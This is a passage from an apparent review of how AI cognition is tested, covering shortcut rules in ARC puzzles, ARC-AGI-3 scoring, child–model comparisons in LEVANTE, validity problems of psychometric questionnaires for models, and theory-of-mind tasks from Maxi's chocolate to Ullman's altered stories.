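In the puzzle about the top and bottom shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule, while Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit for their colour, and deleting the first two. Gemini's rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent digits and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right grid.

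These are the results with medium reasoning effort and with the models allowed to run Python code:

| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Intended rule, when the grid was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Digits | 76% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Digits | 60% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Digits | 55% | 80% |
| o3 | Images | 29% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 6% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 7% | 58% |
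| People | Images | 73% | 91% of classifiable rules |

When only the grids were scored, o3 did slightly better than people. But it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for over a quarter of its correct grids, compared with about 7 per cent of people's correct grids.

The human figure of 91 per cent is uncertain because, for about 19 per cent of correct grids, people's rules were missing or too vague to classify. If people used unintended rules for all of those grids, the human share would fall to 74 per cent, about the same as o3's 73 per cent. That is unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 18 percentage points. The earlier study also collected no rules for grids that people got wrong.

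People and models also saw the tasks in different formats. People might use shortcuts too if they had to work from rows of digits, but nobody has tested this. o3's share of intended rules was no higher with images, which suggests that the digits aren't the whole explanation. But o3 could use Python to turn an image back into numbers, and it had to give its answer in digits.

### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

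All this assumes that a model's stated rule is related to how it found the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, even when both were wrong. The two matched in 92 to 98 per cent of cases with digits. A wrong grid that follows exactly from a wrong rule is fairly good evidence that the two are connected.

A model's stated rule does not show that the model used that rule to produce the grid. The model could find the answer another way and then write a description that fits, as people sometimes do when asked to explain themselves. The stated rules also vary between runs. When the researchers ran the same 48 test grids three times, each model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases. A single stated rule is therefore little evidence of how a model usually solves that puzzle, though the overall share of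 rules in each group was stable.

A more direct check is to build new grids on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers, as the chick task does for hidden objects. One ConceptARC puzzle concerns the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, but Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This shortcut works on all the puzzle's test grids, so scores on them can't reveal it. A new grid in which the bottom shape was densely filled would reveal it.

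In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, with ten test grids each instead of three. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. They tested only models that anyone can download, which are weaker than the leading commercial ones.

The model got all ten grids right in only 23 per cent of the puzzles, but it may have known the rule in some of the others. A model that knew a rule perfectly but miscopied one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The model solved 63 per cent of all the test grids, and if those successes had been spread evenly at random, it would have completed a full set of ten about 1 per cent of the time. It must therefore have had a reliable method for some puzzles and a partial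 one, or none, for others.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded activity inside the models after they had read the examples. They measured how often this activity was more similar for two puzzles that shared a property than for two that did not, where chance is 50 per cent. In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure reached 73 per cent for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving, and was 64 per cent at the same point for puzzles that shared a concept. Visual similarity between puzzles explained little of this, so the model does represent something more general than individual grids. The researchers did not alter the activity to see if the answers changed, so it is unknown whether the model uses that representation to find the answer.

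### Knowing the rule and misreading the picture

With images, by contrast, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. o3 stated the rule for 40 per cent of the test grids, whether or not its output was correct, but produced the correct output for only 29 per cent. The figures were 24 and 6 per cent for Gemini, and 14 and 7 per cent for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put a shape slightly out of place or confused colours. Such visual errors affected between 49 and 77 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. Access to Python helped o3 a great deal, probably because it could use image-processing software to measure the grid.

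Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts when they read digits and understated it when they read images. Even with digits, puzzles on some concepts were harder for reasons unrelated to the concept. In puzzles about counting, the answer is often a single short row, and o3 scored 80 per cent to people's 61. In puzzles about cleaning up a noisy picture, the solver has to reproduce almost the whole grid, and o3 scored 47 per cent to people's 89. Part of that gap probably comes from having to copy so much of the grid.

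### Altered alphabets and altered digits

Older studies changed the puzzle instead of asking for the rule. In one kind of puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must say what pqrs should change to. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy, including letter puzzles like this one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and GPT models the same puzzles with an altered alphabet, in which some letters had swapped places or symbols replaced letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse, which suggests that the models had relied on the familiar alphabet.

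The drop has more than one possible cause. To find the successor of a letter in a scrambled alphabet, a model has to locate the letter in a list and move one place along. It could make a mistake in that step even if it had identified the analogy. The models tested are also long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

Beger and colleagues applied the same idea to ARC with a newer model, GPT-5.2, replacing each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "#". Its average score over two runs fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the original ARC, and from 23 to 15 per cent on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. They attribute the fall to training on ARC puzzles in their usual form. The symbols may also be harder for the model to process, just as digit grouping caused difficulty in arithmetic, so the test would be stronger with several different replacements. The model kept most of its score on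 the original ARC, which memory of digit patterns alone would not explain.

Other evidence also suggests that models' training data includes a lot of ARC material. Testers gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle in digits without mentioning ARC or any colours. Its reasoning included the labels green for 3 and magenta for 6, which match ARC's colour code.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles need several steps of reasoning. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without extended reasoning scored 0 per cent and reasoning systems scored in single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5 per cent on the original ARC.

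ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action, including undoing a move and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and each adds new difficulties level by level (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Of the 135 games, 110 are not public. A player that acts at random should win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts.

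The score compares the number of actions with what people needed on their first try:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If people need 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Credit for using fewer actions than people is capped. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15.

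Squaring penalises trial and error, but it can rank an agent that finishes a game below one that doesn't. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent for the game, while one that matches people on the first three levels and never solves the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40 per cent. Readers therefore need the results for each level as well as the total to judge whether an agent can work out a game.

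Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so it leaves out the people who got stuck.

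When the test launched, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent. GPT-6 reached 99.95 per cent in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent in November, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra's score depended heavily on the software connecting it to the game. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent. When OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. The games were the same, so the lower score mainly reflected what the model had kept in memory. With OpenAI's software and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent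 of levels.

An earlier dispute was about whether models perceive the games in ARC-AGI-3 well enough to play them. The ARC Prize Foundation argued at launch that they do, because Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0 to 97 per cent when researchers gave it specially built software. With the same software, its score on another game stayed at 0. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* holds in its subtitle that "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3".

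Efficiency here is measured by actions taken in the game. Reasoning and internal calculations don't count as actions, so there is no limit on how much a model can reason between moves. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried.

Astra's notes are better evidence of a rule than the explanations in the ConceptARC study, because in the standard set-up the model had to rely on its notes to continue. It recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next, in a shorthand it made up as it played. An experimenter could change one line of the notes and see whether the next moves changed accordingly.

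Near-perfect scores on hidden games, in fewer moves than people need, rule out blind search and make memorised solutions very unlikely, but the models could still have been trained heavily on similar games. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones to guard against this, but a company can generate and train on any number of lookalikes. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of general intelligence, because every game has fixed rules and a definite goal.

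## A standard test battery given to children and to models

Only about ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, so the human baseline is weak. Developmental psychologists have stronger baselines because they give the same tasks to many children and check how reliable the answers are. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave six such tasks to 22 language models that accept images.

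### The tasks, the children and the models

The tasks come from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), an open project that collects data on children's development in several countries. All six are multiple-choice:

- **Vocabulary:** choose which of four pictures matches a word.
- **Sentence understanding:** choose which of four pictures matches a sentence.
- **Mathematics:** answer questions that range from recognising numerals to fractions.
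- **Matrix reasoning:** choose the image that completes a three-by-three pattern.
- **Mental rotation:** decide which of two shapes is the original turned round, when the other is its mirror image.
- **Theory of mind:** answer questions about what the people in a story believe and feel.

The comparison uses 309,108 answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Of the children, 1,020 took the tasks at school in Colombia, 188 in a laboratory in Canada and 339 at home in Germany.

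Anyone can download 19 of the models, which range from 256 million to 38 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The other three are the commercial models GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Every model answered every English item at least ten times, and the researchers shuffled the answer options between runs.

The shuffling was an important control. In preliminary tests, three models with extra training in spatial reasoning each scored 59 per cent on mental rotation, where guessing gives 50. A model could score exactly 59 per cent by favouring one position. Once the researchers corrected for position, none of the models they tried reliably beat chance.

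The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. One small model scored from 28 to 57 per cent in mathematics, depending on the prompt. An "expert" prompt raised one model's matrix-reasoning score by 13 percentage points but lowered that of a smaller model in the same family by 20. Tan and colleagues chose the same short prompt for every model, which is fair, but some models could probably have done better with a different one.

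### One scale for ability and difficulty

The children did not all answer the same questions. To avoid boring or frustrating them, the software gave harder items to children who were doing well, so a simple percentage would have made strong children look weaker than they were. Item-response theory, a standard method in educational testing, gets round this by placing each child's ability (θ) and each item's difficulty (δ) on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the formula is:

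chance of a right answer = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

This is the function σ that Burden and colleagues used for Animal-AI, applied to θ − δ, so the chance is again 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty.

Suppose Ana and Ben each get 20 of 30 questions right, but Ana's questions all have a difficulty of −1 and Ben's a difficulty of 1. A success rate of 20 in 30 corresponds to an ability 0.69 above the questions' difficulty. Ana's ability is therefore −1 + 0.69 = −0.31, and Ben's is 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. The formula also predicts that Ana would get about 21 per cent of Ben's questions right, and that Ben would get about 94 per cent of Ana's.

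In practice, statistical software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. The LEVANTE version also allows for guessing, since a child who guesses at random gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time.

### Hard tasks, hard items and wrong answers

Larger models were generally more accurate. The models did well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, but poorly on matrix reasoning. All of them, including the commercial ones, scored roughly at chance on mental rotation. Specialised vision programs can learn mental rotation, so the failure is not a limit of machine vision in general.

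Tan and colleagues then made three comparisons between models and children, beginning with whether the same tasks were hard for both. The researchers used the formula to estimate how every child would have done on every item, and correlated the average for each task with the models' scores. The correlations were positive and tended to be higher for larger models. But even the commercial models' scores correlated less strongly with the children's than two random halves of the children did with each other, mainly because the models were so good at vocabulary and so bad at mental rotation. With only six tasks, one or two unusual results can change a correlation a lot.

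The second comparison tested whether models and children found the same items hard within a task. Most correlations were positive but small. In mathematics, children were relatively good at addition and bad at multiplication and fractions, while the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, and the models showed the reverse pattern, although this means little when their overall scores are close to chance. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item in this comparison right, so there was no way to tell which items they found harder.

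The third comparison was between the wrong answers. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model's answers would serve as a forecast of the children's. If p is the share of children who choose an option and q is the share of the model's runs that choose it, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the options. It is zero when the shares match exactly. Here is an invented vocabulary item:

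| | Right picture | Picture B | Picture C | Picture D | Divergence from children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Model X | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Model Y | 70% | 5% | 20% | 5% | 0.21 |
| Model Z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.4 |

Models X and Y are equally accurate, but only X makes the children's mistakes. Z's divergence is huge because it never chose pictures that some children chose. The formula cannot handle a share of zero, so the researchers added one in a trillion to each share, which still treats the missing answers as almost impossible. The measure is therefore unstable with only ten runs. In about 85 per cent of ten-run tests, a model with exactly the children's preferences would miss at least one of C and D, and would look very unlike the children.

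In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the larger models answered more like the more able children, and the smallest models answered more like the less able children. Small models may make childlike mistakes, but the similarity could also arise because weak children and weak models both guess a lot, and random guesses look alike. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model.

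### When the same score means the same thing

Suppose a child gets the addition questions right and the fraction questions wrong, a model does the opposite, and both score 50 per cent. That score is a reason to expect trouble with fractions from the child but not from the model. Psychologists would say that the test lacks measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two populations if subjects with the same level of the ability or trait it measures have the same chance of getting each score, whichever population they belong to.

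LEVANTE's designers do not even compare children's abilities between countries, because the samples and testing conditions differ too much. Total scores cannot answer the question in the paper's subtitle, "Is Your VLM Smarter Than a 5th Grader?" (a VLM is a vision-language model). The patterns across items are more informative and suggest that some items work differently for models than for children.

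Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that AI needs tests of its own. They compare giving a model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the arm has no pulse. Their main example is a personality item meant to measure open-mindedness, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". An item's loading is the strength of the link between the answers and the trait, and its square is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. Among 470 people, the loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36 per cent of the variation. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so it explained only 6 per cent.

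The comparison is a little odd because it sets differences between people against differences between runs of one model. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

### Personality questionnaires

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoided this problem by treating each of 56 models as one respondent. Their method relies on pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might answer 4 and 2. A model that answers 4 to both is agreeing regardless of what the statement says. Half the difference between the answers gives the trait, measured from the midpoint of 3, and their average minus 3 gives the bias:

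| | "I worry" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| Model that agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 0 | +1 |

Bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between respondents among 20,993 people, depending on the trait, and 81 to 90 per cent among the models. Five models gave the same number to every statement. The ten commercial models were less biased than the other models but more biased than the average person.

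These percentages describe differences between models, so they would also be high if all the models had nearly the same personality. Other results also suggest that the questionnaires are unreliable. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, the models' answers were very consistent when all the items were scored in the same direction, but this consistency disappeared when half of them were reversed. A high reliability score can therefore come entirely from a tendency to agree. Behavioural tests of risk-taking had the same problem, because a model that prefers option B appears risk-seeking whenever B is the gamble.

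On the other side, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Developing the PsyCogMetrics AI Lab to Evaluate Large Language Models*, cite a 2025 study in which GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 met the usual criteria for validity, including predictive validity, and did so better than older models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) cites work showing that models can produce stable profiles and that prompts can steer them towards a chosen personality. Steering shows that a model can play a character consistently, but not that it has a personality without being prompted to adopt one.

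Predictive validity is the strongest argument for using these questionnaires, because a score that predicts behaviour is useful whatever it measures, but the evidence for it is mixed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire written specially for models and still found that their self-reports differed from their behaviour. Tests designed for AI therefore need checking against behaviour as much as tests borrowed from human psychology do.

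### General intelligence and general scales

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a general factor, *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. Models show the same tendency more strongly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer found that one factor explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

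A strong general factor may reflect something other than intelligence. In a group of children aged 5 to 12, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Models also differ in size and age, and newer, larger models are better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) included model size in the analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. The resulting ability estimates also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on the effects of scale. Ilić and Gignac, whose work Krakauer discusses, prefer to call the factor "achievement", because it resembles acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

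A single scale can still help rank models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied a formula related to the Rasch formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as one long item. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, as LEVANTE does with Ana and Ben. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to a separate collection of results and ranked 74 models in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.84). However, a single number does not capture some specialisation. Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

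*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales instead of one. Written rubrics define the levels of each scale, and a language model applies them to rate how much a question requires of each ability, such as logical reasoning or scientific knowledge. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand it can meet. If a model reaches level 2 on a scale and a question requires level 4, the method predicts that the model will fail and shows which ability is too low.

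Because the rubrics fix the levels, a model's profile doesn't change when other models join the comparison, whereas a general factor can. To predict results more accurately, the researchers trained separate programs on the questions' rated demands and the results of 15 models. These programs predicted success on individual questions from new benchmarks better than programs that learned directly from the questions' text. The method as a whole is a reasonable compromise between borrowing human tests and starting afresh. It keeps human concepts, such as reasoning, that help explain a model's results and drops others, such as working memory, that seem less informative about machines.

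### Many experiments in one format

Six tasks are a small sample of what psychologists have studied. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format, so that people and models could get matching instructions, materials and response options. An AI agent drafts each conversion and a researcher compares it with the original, which takes about an hour per experiment. The experiments cover everyday reasoning about topics such as physical events, causes and blame. Many of the questions have no right answer, so CogGym measures how closely a model's average responses follow people's.

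The researchers tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They measured fit with R², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's answers account for. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with images and 0.43 with video. The researchers estimated that a perfect match would score between 0.92 and 0.95, based on splitting the human participants in half and comparing the halves.

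That ceiling is probably a little too high, because both halves of the participants took part in the same study. Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62 on the same experiments. The gap is smaller by this standard, but still too large to attribute to unreliable human data or faulty conversions.

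There is also little sign that the models differed from people because they were cleverer. Only 11 experiments reported accuracy. On those, people averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini resembled people more closely on the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs.

To check for contamination, the researchers asked models to name the paper that each experiment came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175 correctly, but the models that named the most papers showed no significant link between recognising a study and matching its results. This check is partial, since a model could have learned a study's findings without being able to recall its title.

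CogGym does not yet handle experiments in which the next question depends on the last answer. It includes games in which each player makes a single choice, but not repeated games or other extended interactions between participants.

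## Tests of whether an agent understands what others believe

In one of the six LEVANTE tasks, participants answer questions about what the people in a story believe and feel. The task draws on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and feelings to others and use them to explain or predict what they do. Cooperation may depend on this ability because partners often have to act before they can see each other's next move. Two people carrying a sofa round a corner do better if each can tell which way the other means to turn. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) make the same point about social life in general in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Some cooperation needs no theory of mind, however. For example, drivers can avoid each other just by keeping to one side of the road.

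### The false-belief task

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, cite two requirements for a test of theory of mind. The other person's mental state must differ from the subject's own, and no easier process should be enough to pass. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner met the first requirement in 1983 with a story about a boy called Maxi:

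1. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard.
2. Maxi goes out to play.
3. His mother takes the chocolate out, eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard.
4. Maxi comes home. Where will he look for the chocolate?

The right answer is the blue cupboard, where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. A child who goes by where it really is will point to the green one. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57 per cent of those aged four to six did, and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

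A child who names the chocolate's real location fails the test, but a child could still pass by always naming the first hiding place. In a control story, Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, so the right answer is the green cupboard and a child using this shortcut fails.

Younger children may also fail because the question is hard to follow. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) lists a version without questions, in which 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor searched in a place that did not match her belief. But the infants may have looked longer only because they had not seen the actor reach there before.

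### The guesser-knower task

Animals cannot answer questions about a story like Maxi's, so experimenters let them choose whose advice to follow. In 1990 Daniel Povinelli and colleagues had one person, the knower, hide food in one of several containers while a second person, the guesser, was out of the room. A chimpanzee could see who was hiding the food but not where. The guesser then returned, and the two people pointed to different containers. A chimpanzee that understands that seeing leads to knowing should choose the container the knower points to.

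The chimpanzees learned to follow the knower only after many rewarded trials. They could have learned a simpler rule, such as choosing whoever had stayed in the room. To exclude that rule, the experimenters had a third person hide the food while the knower watched and the guesser stood in the room with a bag over the head. The chimpanzees mostly chose the knower again. But when Povinelli later looked at the first few of these trials separately, he found that the chimpanzees had chosen at chance, so they may have quickly learned a second rule. The first trials in a new condition are therefore the most informative, because the subject has not yet had a chance to learn from rewards.

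In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should test language models for this kind of associative learning and base their conclusions on several different tests, as animal researchers do.

### Helpers, hinderers and a bouncing climber

Theory of mind includes recognising aims as well as beliefs. The puppet experiments with infants described earlier show how hard it is to test whether an agent recognises aims. The infants reached for the puppet that had helped the climber, but they may just have liked seeing the climber bounce at the top of the hill.

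The 2007 team had run controls. It checked whether infants simply preferred upward movement, for example, and found no clear preference. But none of its controls dealt with the bounce, which came only after the climber had been helped. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues varied the bounce, as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes:

| When the climber bounced | Prediction if infants like helpers | Prediction if infants like bouncing | Infants' choice |
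|---|---|---|---|
| Only when helped | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| Only when hindered | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
| Both times | Helper | No preference | Evenly split |

The original experiment had only the first row, where both explanations predict the same choice. The other two rows favour bouncing.

The first team's lead author objected that the climber's goal was unclear in the new version. If so, the infants saw no helping and could choose only by the bounce. The 2012 results would then show that bouncing can sway infants, but not why the infants in the first study chose the helper. The 37-laboratory replication found no preference for the helper, so there may have been little to explain. A control rules out only the explanation the experimenter had in mind, and it helps to check that a result replicates before debating its cause.

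### Early claims about language models

Mitchell thinks this kind of back-and-forth is rare in AI research, but false-belief tests have produced some. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 false-belief tasks to several generations of models. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40 per cent of them. A version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds do.

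Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. One of the originals goes like this:

1. John, Mark, a cat, a box and a basket are in a room. John puts the cat in the basket and goes to school.
2. Mark moves the cat to the box and goes to work.
3. John comes back and enters the room. He doesn't know what happened while he was away.

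GPT-3.5 then had to complete the sentence "John thinks that the cat is in the". It correctly gave "basket" a probability of 98 per cent. Ullman then replaced the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent plastic box. John can now see the cat as he comes in, so he should think it is in the box. GPT-3.5 gave "chest" 94 per cent and "box" 0 per cent. When the sentence was about where John would look, it gave "chest" 90 per cent and "box" 2 per cent. It still got the answer wrong when the story added that John looked carefully around the room.

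These answers are consistent with a simple rule of naming the place where the cat was when John left. In another variation, Ullman asked where Mark, who had put the cat in the box himself, thinks it is. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99 per cent.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly but cannot do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the answers instead of learning to multiply. In a reply quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski pointed out that Ullman had used only two of the 40 tasks.

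In an earlier draft, Ullman reported that GPT-3.5 had also failed a question about a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The failure turned out to be caused by an extra space between two sentences. With a single space, the model favoured the right answer. This is further evidence that GPT-3.5 was fragile, but it also shows that a result from a single prompt can establish little.

Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), had much stricter controls. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three matching stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model answered all 16 prompts about these eight stories correctly. A model that was right 98 per cent of the time, with random errors, would solve only 72 per cent of the tasks (0.98¹⁶). GPT-3.5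 solved 20 per cent and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which was again about the level of six-year-olds.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. According to the summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models were close to perfect on false beliefs, and GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony. The GPT models did badly on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful by mistake, such as calling a friend's new curtains ugly. LLaMA2 did as well as people or better on the faux pas test.

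One question in the faux pas test is whether the speaker knew the hurtful fact. The right answer is always no, so a subject biased towards assuming ignorance can score well without understanding the story. LLaMA2 tended to assume ignorance, and its advantage disappeared when Strachan and colleagues varied how likely the speaker was to know. GPT-4 had mostly avoided committing to an answer, and it did much better when asked which answer was more likely. The ranking of the two models on the original test was therefore misleading.

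Later question-and-answer tests were harder. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) asked about mental states nested inside one another, as in "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on questions with six nested states.

### Predicting an opponent in a game

All these tests put the subject outside the story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead made the subject a player in two games that reward predicting the opponent. They compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of models from 2025 and earlier.

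In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and the opponent is an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and also allowed for the effect of its own choices on what the employee would expect. People thought that they were playing another person. After 150 rounds, the researchers checked which of several formulas best predicted each group's choices. The main ones were:

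- **Reward learning:** repeat whatever has paid off, without considering the employer.
- **First-order prediction:** estimate how often the employer inspects and respond to that.
- **Second-order prediction:** also allow for the employer's reaction. An employee who has shirked several times expects an inspection and works.

Second-order prediction was the best fit for both people and GPT-5. GPT-5 earned 26.6 cents a round, not significantly different from people's average of about 27 points. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned between 14 and 19.

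Reward learning fit GPT-4.1 better than the other formulas did, but it still described the model poorly. It predicted that GPT-4.1 would work in 59 per cent of rounds, when it actually worked in 5 per cent. The formula for GPT-5 was much better. It closely reproduced how often the model worked and how much it earned, although it predicted that GPT-5 would change its choice in 43 per cent of rounds and the model did so in 53 per cent.

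Earnings don't directly measure how well an agent predicts others' choices either. Gemini's earnings rose from 14.2 to 22.4 when the prompt made it predict the employer's choice first, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels. A level-0 program does not model the player. The best reply is always one level above the opponent. Suppose you have been playing rock. A level-1 program predicts rock again and plays paper, so your best reply is scissors. A level-2 program predicts that you will switch to scissors and plays rock, so your best reply is paper.

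GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs and was the only group that did better as its opponents became more sophisticated. People adapted clearly to the level-0 program, partly to the level-1 program and not at all to the level-2 program.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the models saw a record of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and had only three seconds to choose a move. These differences may explain much of GPT-5's advantage over people, but they do not explain why it improved against harder opponents. GPT-5 clearly used what it had learned about its opponents, but it is less certain that it attributed beliefs to them, because they followed fixed rules and a player could work out the pattern from the moves alone.

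### Altered stories in newer models

De Haan and colleagues checked whether newer models still fail Ullman's variations. They wrote new stories on the same principles, because the originals have been public since 2023. A model got full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning and half marks for coming close or correcting itself. The table shows the average score of four models that reason before answering (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini) and the score of Claude with reasoning switched off.

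| Change to the story | Reasoning models | Claude without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled container is transparent | 94% | 50% |
| The character cannot read | 81% | 75% |
| A trusted friend says what is inside | 94% | 100% |
| The character filled the container and wrote the label | 88% | 50% |
| Somebody phones to announce the move | 100% | 75% |
| The object moves between transparent containers | 13% | 0% |
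| The object is on top of the containers, not inside | 0% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 failed all these variations in 2023, so the improvement is large, except in the last two rows. In the final story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Every model answered that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower would be in plain view. In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as "a classic false belief task".

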